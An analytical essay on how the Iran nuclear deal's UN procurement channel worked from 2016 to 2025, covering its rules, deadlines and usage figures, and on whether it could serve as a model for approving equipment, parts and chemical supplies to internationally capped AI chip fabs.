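# The Iran nuclear deal's procurement channel as a model for approving equipment and parts supply to capped chip fabs

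## The Iran deal's import channel and the idea of a capped chip fab

The procurement channel in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal governed Iran's imports of certain nuclear and dual-use items. Dual-use items are goods, materials, software or technology with both civilian and weapons uses. From 2016 to 2025, a state needed permission from the UN Security Council before it could sell Iran these items or let a company under its jurisdiction do so. The Council acted on the advice of a working group of participants in the deal, including Iran.

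Some researchers now propose international limits on the production of advanced AI chips. A chip factory under such a limit would still buy machines, parts and chemicals from abroad, and some of those purchases would also help it break the limit, so somebody would have to decide which sales to allow. In the Iran channel, an international body made these decisions sale by sale, with the buyer present. The question is which parts of its procedure would carry over to chip factories.

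### What the deal limited, and why imports mattered

Iran's 2015 nuclear deal, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (JCPOA), was with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the EU. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, including uranium enrichment and research and development. In return, the others agreed to lift the UN, multilateral and national sanctions tied to that programme, and to take steps on Iran's access to trade, technology, finance and energy.

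The deal centred on uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the fissile isotope, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. The same centrifuges can make fuel for a power reactor or, with more enrichment, material for a bomb. Katherine Bauer and Elana DeLozier describe some of the deal's main terms in *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 1)* (Washington Institute, 2018). Iran agreed to ship any enriched uranium above 300 kilograms abroad in exchange for natural uranium. It also agreed to turn its underground enrichment plant at Fordow into a centre for producing radioisotopes, and to redesign its reactor at Arak to produce less weapons-grade plutonium.

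Inspectors could watch the sites that Iran declared, but undeclared sites were a harder problem. Monitoring imports gave other governments some help with it, because Iran had built up its centrifuge programme with foreign parts. According to a timeline by the Wisconsin Project, a nonproliferation research group, Iran launched the programme in 1985. Two years later a foreign intermediary offered it a disassembled centrifuge, drawings for a complete plant and materials for 2,000 machines. (Iran says it received only the drawings and some components.) In the 1990s, analysts at the Washington Institute write, Iran set up front companies, placed orders in the name of university research and routed components through third countries. Iran Watch's *Illicit Nuclear Trade Continues Despite Procurement Channel* adds that Iran has often sought aluminium alloys and carbon fibre abroad, which can be used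 in centrifuge rotors if they meet the right specifications. A secret enrichment plant would probably have needed more such imports.

According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel*, an effective channel would give other governments some confidence that Iran was neither buying goods for undeclared work, such as a covert centrifuge plant, nor stockpiling them for a surge in nuclear capacity if the deal collapsed. Stockpiling is also an important concern for chips.

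The JCPOA used an approval channel, though a ban would have been simpler to police, because the deal left Iran a civil nuclear programme and the work at Fordow and Arak needed outside help. Ordinary industry also buys many dual-use items, and lifting sanctions was meant to open it to trade. But unrestricted trade was risky too. *Provisions to Limit Future Iranian Illicit Procurements for Its Nuclear Programs*, an earlier paper from the same institute, written before the deal, warned that even explicitly banned transfers might become harder to stop once business with Iran grew and governments stopped treating its nuclear programme as a major issue. It named China and middle economic powers such as Turkey as particular concerns, and urged the six powers to address the problem in the agreement itself.

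The negotiators created a system of prior approval. *Information on the Procurement Channel*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), explains that states sent their proposals to the Security Council, which forwarded them to the Procurement Working Group. This group belonged to the Joint Commission, the body of all JCPOA participants that oversaw the agreement. It reviewed sales for Iran's permitted nuclear work and sales of dual-use items to civilian buyers outside the nuclear programme, using control lists that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, already maintained. The EEAS's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (14 January 2016) contains the group's working arrangements and optional forms for applying and for certifying the end use.

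### What a leading-edge fab buys

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. "Leading-edge" fabs use the finest current manufacturing processes and make the main AI processors. Mizuho Bank describes the central step, photolithography. The fab coats a wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and shines light through a glass plate that carries part of the circuit pattern. The resist then protects the areas of the wafer that later steps must not alter, and the fab repeats the cycle layer after layer. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites OECD figures of more than 1,000 process steps in total and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals.

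Four kinds of purchase matter most for an approval channel: lithography tools, spare parts, service (including software support), and photoresist.

The finest layers usually need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print the coarser layers. In 2025 ASML sold 327 lithography systems of all types, including 27 used ones. Demand has since exceeded what the company can build. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, reported that third-quarter sales were €11.7 billion and that customers were continuously raising their forecasts of how many machines they will need. ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027.

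Besides lithography scanners, a chip production line needs tools to deposit and etch materials and to clean and inspect wafers. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan lead in making these tools. Each type does a different job, so a fab cannot make up for a missing etcher by buying another scanner.

Parts and service are a large business. Service and "field options", meaning upgrades to machines already in a fab, brought ASML €8.2 billion of its €32.7 billion in sales in 2025, about a quarter. ASML's *Financial performance* attributes the line's 26.2% growth over 2024 to more machines in the field, heavier use of them by some customers, and more upgrades to EUV systems. The line therefore combines work that keeps a machine running with work that makes it faster, which an approving body would have to separate.

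Photoresist comes mostly from Japan. Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era* (2026) puts the combined EUV resist market share of three firms, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical, at about 90%. A press estimate relayed by TrendForce gives Japan as a whole 95% of EUV resist and more than 70% of all photoresist. According to the same report, China depends almost entirely on Japanese suppliers for the resists used in its more advanced DUV processes. On either EUV figure, a handful of firms in one country could stop the supply.

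There are also few buyers. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them in AI hardware. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that this concentration is what makes it feasible to monitor new chip production, and that monitoring would become substantially harder if the supply chain spread out. Barnett doesn't expect a new manufacturing method to spread it out soon, since such methods have historically taken decades to mature.

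### What a cap would mean

A capped fab is a chip fab whose output or capacity is limited by an international agreement. No such fab exists. The proposals differ on what the limit would count, and that choice determines how much an equipment channel would have to control.

One option is to count finished chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests on-site inspections to verify that a fab makes no more than a maximum number of chips, or makes only authorised designs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments allocate production quotas to their chipmakers under an international agreement. Its models are the US Drug Enforcement Administration's quotas for controlled drugs and OPEC's oil output targets. A chipmaker that exceeded its quota could lose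 access to lithography tools and other inputs.

The other option is to limit capacity, which the industry usually measures in wafer starts, the number of wafers a fab begins to process in a month. Some processes make both AI chips and phone chips, so a fab could stay within a quota on AI chips for years while its lines had room for several times as many. If the agreement failed, it could switch those lines to AI chips without buying new machines. A capacity limit would prevent this, but only if somebody controls what enters the fab, including upgrades and replacements, which can raise capacity. ASML's *Strategic report* lists the current EUV model at 230 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for its predecessor.

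### The closest existing proposal

The nearest thing to a procurement channel for fabs is Article VI of a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) presents the treaty, which would ban AI training above a set amount of computation and put nearly all AI chips into monitored data centres. Article VI covers the supply of new chips and the machines that make them, and its transfer rules depend on the item and the buyer.

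| What is for sale | Within or between parties | To non-parties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips | Presumed approved, and tracked | Presumed denied |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Needs consensus of the Executive Council | Presumed denied |
| Other advanced chips, and equipment for making them | Unrestricted | Only with authorisation and tracking |

The Executive Council, the treaty's governing body, would at first consist of only the United States and China. When deciding on an equipment sale, it would assess the risk that the receiving party might divert the equipment or withdraw from the agreement. A separate technical body would track the equipment. The rule also covers transfers within a party, so an American toolmaker selling to a fab in Arizona would need China's consent. The Iran channel, by contrast, governed only what other states supplied to Iran.

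Article VI also lets the Council limit the world's annual production of AI chips. Scher and colleagues want the limit to allow for replacing old chips and modest growth, but prevent a build-up of production capacity that would permit a "breakout", a dash for the forbidden technology before others can react.

The argument for controlling manufacturing equipment more strictly than chips is that equipment can go on producing chips for many years. Chips wear out or fall behind within a few years, so a mistaken sale does limited damage. Scher and colleagues worry most about a country that joins the agreement, uses the access that membership brings to build a chip supply chain, and then leaves. The argument seems right for equipment, but it applies less well to the supplies a fab uses up. A bottle of photoresist adds nothing to a country's capacity five years later unless the country can store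 it or copy it.

The draft has gaps that matter for anyone who would have to run the channel. Its definition of equipment covers lithography, deposition, etch, metrology, test and packaging tools, and leaves a fuller list to an annex that nobody has written. Spare parts, service and photoresist do not appear. (Article VI does tell the technical body to coordinate monitoring of "key inputs to chip production", so photoresist might come in that way, for monitoring if not for approval.)

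The more serious problem is in the bottom row of the table. Equipment for non-AI chips moves freely between parties, yet Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. A scanner that a fab buys for phone processors can later print AI processors. The exemption's reliability therefore depends on the checks on how the fab uses the machine after delivery.

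Few other proposals include both caps on chip production and export controls on fab equipment. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals and verification studies. Seven include a registry of where chips are, and six include tracking of chip production. Only two include export controls on fab equipment, and only those two cap chip production: the MIRI draft and the quota scheme of Al Ramiah and colleagues. The comparison is not exhaustive, because it leaves out work that deals only with institutional design or proposes a single measure.

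Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a wider list of controlled items than the MIRI draft does. Their register would include EUV systems, the Zeiss optics and Cymer lasers that go into lithography machines, photomasks, process gases and specialty photoresists. An international body would collect declarations and audit suppliers and fabs, and it could cut violators off from future supply. This scheme mostly tracks where items have gone. The Iran channel is the more detailed model for deciding on individual sales, with an application, a reviewing group and a statement of end use. Scher and colleagues do not list the Iran channel among their precedents for Article VI, which include the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Cold War embargo on technology for the Communist bloc.

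The model may not transfer neatly to capped fabs. Iran was a single buyer with many possible sellers, many of which made fairly ordinary industrial goods, whereas a capped fab would buy constantly from a few well-known firms. The threat also differs. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to hold in the coming years. If so, a secret fab, the counterpart of a hidden centrifuge plant, is a minor worry for now. The larger worry is that a declared fab could lawfully buy one machine or upgrade at a time until it was able to far exceed its cap as soon as its government withdrew from the agreement.

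## How an application passed through the Iran channel

Suppose that in 2017 a British company wanted to sell a precision machine tool to an Iranian car maker. The real early proposals included a range of machine tools, and the buyers came most often from Iran's car industry, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. Such a sale needed a careful look because a machine that cuts engine parts may also be able to cut centrifuge parts. The institute also warns that Iran has used car firms as fronts for illegal nuclear, missile or arms purchases.

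The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* required the Council's approval for the sale, and section 6 of an annex to the JCPOA, available as the EEAS's *Annex IV*, set out the steps of the review. The resolution also declares that the deal's terms should not set a precedent for any other state. That limits the legal arguments governments can base on the Iran case, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying the procedure.

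### Which sales needed approval

The machine tool needed approval because it was on the second of two Nuclear Suppliers Group lists that the resolution adopted. Part 1, the "trigger list", covers nuclear items such as reactor equipment and fuel, and Part 2 covers dual-use items. The approval requirement applied to direct and indirect sales from a state's territory, by its nationals, or using ships and aircraft under its flag, so the British company could not avoid it by shipping from a warehouse in a third country.

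The resolution also required approval for technical assistance, training, finance, investment and brokering related to the supply, manufacture or use of a listed item. An engineer who travelled to Iran to install the machine therefore needed permission, and so did a bank that lent money for the purchase. Iran also needed approval to buy into uranium mines or certain nuclear businesses abroad.

A catch-all clause required a state to seek approval for an unlisted item if the state determined that the item could contribute to enrichment, reprocessing (extracting plutonium from spent fuel) or heavy-water work inconsistent with the deal. The exporting state made this judgement alone, so the clause's scope depended on how each government applied it. Britain read it narrowly. Its guidance for companies, *Exporting to Iran through the Procurement Channel*, said that only items on the two lists had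 to go through the channel, though the government could submit others in exceptional cases.

Some nuclear sales needed only a notice:

| Exempt supplies | Notice to the UN |
| --- | --- |
| Equipment for light-water reactors, low-enriched uranium in finished fuel for them, and dual-use items exclusively for them | To the Security Council, within ten days of the supply |
| Supplies for converting two centrifuge cascades at Fordow to make stable isotopes | To the Council and the Joint Commission, ten days in advance |
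| Supplies for modernising the Arak reactor to the agreed design | To the Council and the Joint Commission, ten days in advance |
| Supplies for Iran's exchange of surplus enriched uranium for natural uranium | To the Council and the Joint Commission, ten days in advance |

A state that used an exemption still needed the right to verify where and how Iran used the goods. If the goods were on either list, the state also had to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, within ten days of supplying them.

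The exemptions for Fordow and Arak are hard to defend as export control. The Institute for Science and International Security reported that Russia had pressed for them with China's help. Those two countries would do the work at the sites. The Institute argued that the exemptions removed American and European control over supplies to some of the most sensitive parts of the programme, though it worried less about the light-water reactors at Bushehr. In the exemptions' defence, all the participants had already agreed to the work at Fordow and Arak, and a second round of approval would have let any of them hold it up. But a participant could agree to a project and still object to some of the machines used in it. The parties to a chip agreement would face the same difficulty if they approved the expansion of a fab and then had to decide whether each tool for it needed separate permission.

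The approval requirement was set to end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. If the IAEA had concluded before then that all of Iran's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, states would only have had to give notice ten working days before each sale.

### What the exporter and the buyer had to supply

Only states could apply to the UN, so the company had to go through its own government. In Britain, it first applied for an export licence from the government's Export Control Joint Unit, which assessed the sale against the country's usual licensing criteria. If the unit refused, the company had 28 days to appeal. The government sent a proposal to the Security Council only if the sale passed.

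Annex IV required each proposal to contain:

- a description of the item
- the names and contact details of the exporter and the importer
- a statement of what the item would be used for and where, with an end-use certificate signed by an Iranian authority
- the export licence number, the contract date and details of transport, if available

The state could send the items in the last line later, but the Council had to have them before the goods left.

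An optional form had fields for further details, including the item's entry on the control list, its quantity and its value. In its notes on the form, the EEAS warned applicants against descriptions as general as "tools" and against giving only a product name. An incomplete proposal was likely to fail. The form had no field for whether another country had already refused to sell the same item to the same buyer, although members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group routinely share such refusals so that a buyer cannot just try the next supplier. The Institute for Science and International Security wanted one added. It reported that Russia had instead proposed deleting the record of past refusals to Iranian buyers.

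One proposal could cover several items and their maintenance. The working group decided on the package as a whole, so an objection to one item would block the rest. If other states had a part in the sale, the first state that needed approval applied for everyone and named the other companies involved. Banking, transport and insurance for an approved sale could count as approved too, provided the state gave the Council the details first. Any item that the proposal had not named needed a new proposal. This was a modest burden for a machine tool, since a buyer can order the likely spares with the machine, but it would be a larger one for a fab, which cannot list in advance every part that will fail.

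The car maker signed the end-use certificate, promising to use the machine only as declared, and an Iranian authority countersigned it. This was the Ministry of Industry, Mine and Trade for civilian goods, and the Atomic Energy Organisation of Iran, which runs the nuclear programme, for goods going to that programme. Early guidance had named the Foreign Ministry as the signatory for civilian goods, according to the Wisconsin Project's *New Guidance on U.N. Procurement Channel Raises Larger Questions about Iran Deal* (2016). The certificate had to be on the authority's headed paper, and the working group did not accept digital signatures.

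The model certificate was quite specific:

- The location had to be the place where the buyer would actually use the machine, and a head office or purchasing department in another city would not do.
- The buyer had to choose one of four descriptions: it would use the goods as received, build them into a named product, pass them on to named users, or show them at a trade fair and send them back.
- Iran undertook not to move the goods to another user within the country without the exporting state's consent.
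- Both signatories promised not to use the machine, or any replica of it, for weapons of mass destruction or the means to deliver them.

A certificate like this proves little by itself. The ministry that signed it had good reason to want the sale, and a government that meant to divert the machine would have signed just as readily. But the certificate ties one machine to one address and one purpose, which gives an inspector something definite to check. The ban on replicas would be much harder to check, since a copy could be anywhere.

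### How the working group decided

The British government emailed its proposal to the UN in New York. Staff there translated it if necessary and passed it to the EU official who coordinated the working group. The coordinator had one working day to send it to the participants, and the review period began once it was sent. The IAEA also received a copy if the goods were for Iran's nuclear programme, so it would not have received one for the car maker's machine.

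Each participant had 20 working days to approve the proposal, reject it or ask for more time. A single request for more time added 10 working days, unless a participant had already objected. If all the participants approved, the coordinator sent a favourable recommendation to the Council at once. If some stayed silent and nobody objected, the proposal went forward as approved on day 30.

Iran and the six powers had one vote each, and any of them could block a proposal. The number of votes fell from seven to six when the United States left the deal in May 2018. The EU coordinator ran the process but took no part in decisions on sales.

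After an objection, any two participants could refer the case to the Joint Commission within five working days, and the Commission then had ten working days to decide. It decided by consensus and the objector was a member, so every participant could veto an import. A referral only gave the others time to persuade the objector, perhaps at a more senior level. The drafters allowed outvoting in disputes about inspectors' access to sites in Iran, where Annex IV let five participants override the rest.

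Iran's vote was of limited use to it. One objection was enough to stop a sale, so a vote was only a power to block, and Iran had little reason to block imports for which its own ministry had signed the certificate. Its seat also let it see which governments had opposed a sale, because the coordinator forwarded each approval and objection to all the participants. With one ally, Iran could also force a referral. A referral could be awkward for an objector that relied on secret intelligence about the buyer, because Annex IV asked objectors to give relevant information to the Joint Commission, where Iran also sat, though it allowed for the need to protect confidential material.

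The rules did not list the grounds on which a participant could object. The Institute for Science and International Security reported that in a trial run in December 2015, Iran argued, with Russian support, that military uses were outside the working group's remit. Under Annex IV as written, a participant that suspected the car maker was buying for a missile factory could still have objected.

The institute's main complaint was that reviewers had too little time. Officials told it that each agency in their governments typically had one to five days to look at a proposal, which is very little for tracing who owns an Iranian company. Because silence led to approval, a slow review could let a bad sale through. A government that had not finished its checks could veto the proposal and invite the seller to try again. But the resolution asked the Joint Commission to review proposals "with a view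 to recommending approval" where they were consistent with the deal, and a government that objected whenever it ran short of time would hardly have been doing that. Until the channel was better established, the institute said, the United States should presume refusal unless it knew that the buyer had no military links and that somebody would check the machine after delivery.

### What the Council's silence meant

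The working group sent its recommendation back to the Security Council. Under paragraph 16 of the UN Security Council resolution, the recommendation stood unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within five working days. If the Council did not act, a favourable recommendation allowed the sale to go ahead, and an unfavourable one blocked it.

Any Council member could call for a vote to reject a recommendation. The UN Security Council's *Security Council tasks under Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2016), a note on the practical arrangements, said that the member should explain its reasons. Rejection required a resolution with nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members, all of which originally sat in the working group. If one of them regretted letting a sale through, any of the other four could veto the reversal. A permanent member that had blocked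 a sale could also veto an attempt to override its objection. Germany and Iran had no permanent seats, so the Council could in theory set aside their objections, but neither text makes clear whether that alone would have approved the sale.

The Council's role was therefore mostly formal. It made the decision legally binding on every UN member, including the many that had no part in the deal, but the working group made the real choice. Missile-related sales were different because the Council itself had to approve each one, so a permanent member could veto it. For the machine tool, a veto could only protect the working group's recommendation from being rejected. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025) confirms that the working group carried on without the United States after 2018. The United States kept its seat on the Council but could no longer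 stop such a sale alone.

The time limits add up as follows, for a proposal that took the longest possible route:

| Stage | Working days allowed | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working group reviews the proposal | 20, plus 10 if a participant asks | 30 |
| Two participants may refer an objection | 5 | 35 |
| Joint Commission decides by consensus | 10 | 45 |
| Security Council may reject the recommendation | 5 | 50 |

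Fifty working days is ten weeks, or slightly more with public holidays. British guidance gave exporters the same maximum. Without a referral, the recommendation was due by working day 35 and the process ended by working day 40, which is eight weeks. If every participant approved at once, it could take little more than a week. These times exclude the British licence check and any translation. The UN Security Council's *Implementation of Security Council Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2017) put the actual time from submission to notification at 46 calendar days, which is between the shortest and longest of these times.

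The two governing texts differ on the deadline. The resolution called for a recommendation within 20 working days, or 30 with an extension, and did not include time for the referral stage. The working group's guidance to states used the longer timetable. A similar system should set out its deadlines in one place.

### The approval letter, delivery and inspection

If the Council approved the sale, it sent the British government an approval letter with a reference number. The letter could travel with the shipment to show customs officers along the way that the sale was lawful. Britain then granted the export licence. The company had to send the government any missing contract and shipping details at least five days before the machine left, so that the government could forward them to the UN. After delivery, Britain had ten days to notify the Council and the IAEA. For a civilian sale, the procedure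 did not require anyone to tell the IAEA about the machine until then.

Who could inspect an item's use depended on which list the item was on. Iran had to give the IAEA access to the places where it meant to use trigger-list items, while for dual-use items it had to let the exporting state verify the use. British officials, rather than international inspectors, would therefore have had to visit the car factory. They could ask the Joint Commission for experts to help, and the Commission could also decide to provide experts when it approved the sale if it thought them necessary.

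The resolution required the exporting state to obtain a right to verify the use and location of any item it supplied, and to be "in a position to exercise effectively" that right. The proposal form had a box for the state to confirm this. But the resolution did not oblige the state to make a visit, and the exporter and Iran were to settle the practical details. The EEAS documents did not require a proposal to describe those arrangements.

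The Institute for Science and International Security thought it was a mistake to leave dual-use checks to the seller's country. It doubted that China, for example, would check its own companies' sales diligently, and it wanted a trusted participant to be able to do the job instead. This is a strong objection, because a government that has just helped a company win an order has little to gain from finding that the buyer misused the goods. Leaving these checks to the seller's country does have a practical logic, since the IAEA's expertise is in nuclear sites and dual-use goods can go to other places, such as car factories. But a similar split would suit chip fabs badly. Nearly everything a fab buys has ordinary commercial uses, so almost all the checking would fall to the countries that sell the tools.

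The texts also left room for dispute over who was responsible for using the channel. The UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation* (2018), a meeting record, records Iran's reply to two reports of possibly unapproved dual-use sales, which was that seeking approval was the "responsibility of the exporting State". Iran was right about the paperwork, since the buyer could not file a proposal. But under Annex IV, all participants in the deal, including Iran, were to engage in these transfers only after approval. On that reading, Iran should have refused delivery of any listed item that arrived without a letter.

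### Refusal, resubmission and confidentiality

A state could resubmit a refused proposal under its original reference number, ideally with an explanation of what it had changed. The participants could supply reasons and questions, which the coordinator compiled and sent to the Council with the negative recommendation, for the Council to pass on to the proposing state. The channel had no appeal process of its own. The British company could still appeal under national procedures, but the Council's decision was binding.

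A state could add information during the review and could update the licence number, contract date or transport details without submitting a new proposal. A change in the quantity, the parties, the end use or the location might require a new one. States could also withdraw a proposal. The first proposal reached the Council on 26 April 2016, and the state behind it withdrew it on 1 June (Oyarzun Marchesi, 2016, *Six-month report of the Facilitator on the implementation of Security Council resolution*). A state unsure about the rules could first ask the working group for guidance. The group aimed to answer within nine working days and could say whether an item needed approval or whether a proposal was complete, but it would not indicate how it would decide.

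All this paperwork was confidential under UN rules, though the Joint Commission reported to the Council every six months on the state of each proposal. The Wisconsin Project complained early on that the public might never see the requests or the decisions. The exporter probably worried more about the governments reviewing its proposal. To get approval, the British company had to let Germany and China, whose own firms also make machine tools, see its customer's name, a detailed description of the product, and perhaps the price. The Joint Commission's *Statement on Confidentiality in the Procurement Working Group* had the participants promise to take no commercial advantage of such information and to respect proprietary rights in it, but set no penalty for breaking that promise.

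## What the channel was used for, 2016 to 2025

This elaborate procedure handled only 52 proposals in nearly ten years. The UN Security Council approved 37 and refused five, and the proposing states withdrew the other ten, according to the Council's *Sixteenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (2023), written by the ambassador who oversaw the resolution that year. Five states had used the channel, including some outside the deal, and proposals took an average of 50 calendar days. The totals were the same in the following December's report (UN Security Council, 2024). In May 2025, a few months before the channel ended, the working group had nothing to review.

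The Council approved 71% of all proposals, or 88% of the 42 that reached a decision. Which figure better reflects the reviewers' attitude depends on why the other ten were withdrawn, which the UN's reports do not explain. A state that learned its proposal would meet objections had good reason to withdraw it, and that kind of withdrawal is effectively a refusal. Other withdrawals may have had nothing to do with objections. The first proposal, for example, was to send goods to an exhibition, and its sponsor may have withdrawn it after five weeks in 2016 because travel plans changed.

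Both figures leave out sales that governments stopped earlier. In early 2017 Kazakhstan considered selling Iran 950 tonnes of natural uranium. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the six powers advised it not to submit a proposal because they would not approve one, and it did not. The institute also described at least two cases in which Iran's Atomic Energy Organisation tried to buy sensitive nuclear materials or facilities abroad and a government made clear it would refuse. National licensing, such as Britain's, would have screened out other sales before the UN saw them. The count of five refusals therefore understates how often governments refused sales, perhaps by a lot.

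### How use rose and fell

The UN received reports on the channel every six months. Their figures show that its use grew until the United States left the deal in May 2018 and then shrank.

| Period ending | New proposals | Total so far | Average time, calendar days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2016 | 1 | 1 | – |
| December 2016 | 5 | 6 | – |
| June 2017 | 10 | 16 | 46 to 47 |
| December 2017 | 8 | 24 | under 49 |
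| June 2018 | 13 | 37 | under 51 |
| December 2018 | 5 | 42 | – |
| June 2019 | 2 | 44 | 48 |
| December 2019 | 0 | 44 | 50 |
| December 2020 (a full year) | 7 | 51 | – |
| June 2021 | 1 | 52 | 50 |
| December 2024 (three and a half years) | 0 | 52 | 50 |

Three-fifths of the proposals arrived in the 18 months to June 2018. Only 15 came later, and a June 2021 UN Security Council report shows that all of them had arrived by then. The channel received no proposals in its final four years, although it remained open.

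The number of states submitting proposals also fell. In the first half of 2018, the working group reviewed 13 proposals from three states. In the second half, it reviewed five new ones, all from one state. The three it reviewed in late 2020 also came from one state. The reports do not name the state in either case or make clear whether it was the same one. No new state used the channel after June 2018.

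The first three refusals came in the second half of 2017, according to the UN Security Council's *Fourth six-month report of the Facilitator* (2017). The other two came after the United States had left the working group, so at least one of the remaining participants was also willing to block a sale. The Council refused none of the last eight proposals, from December 2019 onwards. It approved seven, and the other was withdrawn.

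The time per proposal hardly changed with the caseload. In VCDNP's *The JCPOA Procurement Channel* (2017), an account of a panel discussion at a nonproliferation centre in Vienna, a UN official put the range at 42 to 58 calendar days. A proposal that nobody opposed could take up to 35 working days, or 49 calendar days, which is almost exactly the average. Without the ten extra working days that a participant could request, the limit would have been 35 calendar days, a week less than even the fastest review took. Translation took only a day or two. Participants therefore seem to have used most of the time the rules gave them, even when they had only three or four proposals to consider. A designer should expect the deadline to set the normal speed of a similar channel.

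The working group also kept meeting even when it had nothing to decide. At first it met every three weeks. By late May 2025 it had met 99 times, or nearly two meetings per proposal, and five of those meetings took place during a six-month period when no proposal was under review.

### What was sold, and to whom

The UN's reports give totals but don't describe the goods. The best public account of them is the institute's 2017 breakdown of the first 16 proposals. About two-thirds of the proposals came from Germany, and some appear to have been for equipment that the German government had refused to let companies export before the deal.

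| Declared buyer or purpose | Proposals |
| --- | --- |
| Car industry | 6 |
| Exhibitions and demonstrations | 3 |
| Oil and gas | 2 |
| Aluminium cans | 1 |
| Cement | 1 |
| Dentistry | 1 |
| Pharmaceuticals | 1 |
| Nuclear industry | 1 |

The goods were mostly factory equipment. They included machine tools, a coordinate measuring machine (which precisely checks the dimensions of a finished part), capacitors, carbon fibre and a plunger pump. They also included frequency changers, which control the speed of electric motors, including those in centrifuges. In the only plainly nuclear deal, Russia sent Iran yellowcake, a uranium concentrate, in payment for heavy water.

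The sellers' governments declared these buyers, and the institute did not take the declarations at face value. It listed oil and gas firms, dental firms and car makers among the past fronts for weapons purchases by Iran and other states under sanctions. Nine of the 16 proposals named a buyer in one of those industries. That alone does not make any of the nine suspect, since a country with a large car industry will buy machine tools for it. But it made the typical case hard, because the reviewers had to judge whether an ordinary-looking factory was what it appeared to be, and a list of forbidden items was little help with that.

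Three of the 16 proposals were for temporary exports to Iran. In 2016 a state had asked whether such exports needed approval, and the working group added its answer to the public guidance, as UN Security Council (2016) records. Temporary exports, such as a machine shown at a trade fair, went through the same review as permanent ones.

Exempt trade was busier. Suppliers to light-water reactors had to send only a notice, and notices continued long after proposals had stopped. The institute counted six by mid-2017, covering fuel, technology, reactor internals and machines for loading fuel. UN Security Council (2021) lists eight more for the second half of 2021, and UN Security Council (2022) five for the following half-year. Adding the figures in the other available reports gives 50 notices, although those reports cover little more than half of the channel's life. There were probably many more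 notices than proposals. Fordow and Arak, the exemptions that worried the institute most, accounted for only a handful of notices by June 2018.

### Why so few states applied

When the channel opened, many officials expected a flood of requests, according to the Washington Institute. At the 2017 panel in Vienna, speakers from the UN, the EU and Iran agreed that the process worked but that too few states were using it. They and others offered several explanations for the low use, and changes in the caseload over time help in judging them.

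The channel's slow start has several likely explanations. Behzad Saberi, who represented Iran in the working group, told the panel that Iran needed time to decide which ministries would sign end-use certificates, and that firms and banks had to learn that the channel existed. Commercial contracts also take months to negotiate. These explanations fit the first two years well, when proposals rose from one to ten per half-year.

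Ignorance of the rules probably lasted longer. The Washington Institute's analysts thought that firms in countries with weak export controls might never have heard of the channel. A United Nations report in June 2018, based on what officials had heard during outreach, called on states to do more to explain the procedure. Publicity alone was not enough. By December 2017, the UN's web pages on the resolution had more than 250,000 views, but the Council had received only 24 proposals. A participant at the Vienna panel doubted that much outreach was possible within the channel's ten-year life.

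Banks were a bigger obstacle, because a seller with Security Council approval still had to get paid. The Washington Institute's analysts wrote that many international banks avoided Iranian business altogether and were even less willing to finance dual-use goods. According to the analysts, Iranian companies kept the smuggling networks they had built up under sanctions because foreign banks and suppliers stayed away, and those networks gave the banks and suppliers a reason to stay away.

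Saberi also said that demand inside Iran was weaker than expected. After years of sanctions, factories had learned to make the controlled items themselves or redesigned their production lines to do without them, and they would not quickly return to foreign suppliers. Saberi also made Iran's main complaint to the panel, that other governments were keeping trade away. Weak Iranian demand did not support that complaint, so Saberi's explanation deserves some weight.

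American sanctions best explain the decline in proposals after mid-2018. From November of that year, the United States could penalise companies for much of the trade the channel existed to approve, including sales to the car industry, its largest group of customers. Proposals fell from 13 in the half-year before June 2018 to two in the half-year before June 2019. A June 2019 UN Security Council report summarises a letter in which Russia called it unprecedented to threaten exporters acting in full conformity with a Council decision. Russia proposed "special security mechanisms" to protect them. The working group had been discussing practical measures to keep the channel stable since January 2019, and its May 2025 report still described those discussions but listed no adopted measures.

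Sanctions alone do not explain why the proposals stopped. States submitted eight between December 2019 and June 2021, when the sanctions were fully in force, and none after that. Iran stopped applying the deal's transparency measures in February 2021 and was enriching uranium to 60% by that spring. None of the UN's reports links these steps to the end of the proposals, but probably few governments wanted to sponsor a dual-use sale to Iran by then.

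The exemptions explain some of the missing nuclear cases, since Iran had most reason to buy nuclear goods openly for Bushehr, Fordow and Arak. They do little to explain why so few car makers and cement works applied. Purchases outside the channel, which two governments reported in 2018, could explain more of the missing cases, but nobody knows how large that trade was.

If the United States had stayed in the deal, use of the channel would probably have kept growing. Even at twice the rate of early 2018, the channel would have received about one proposal a week.

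### Critics and participants

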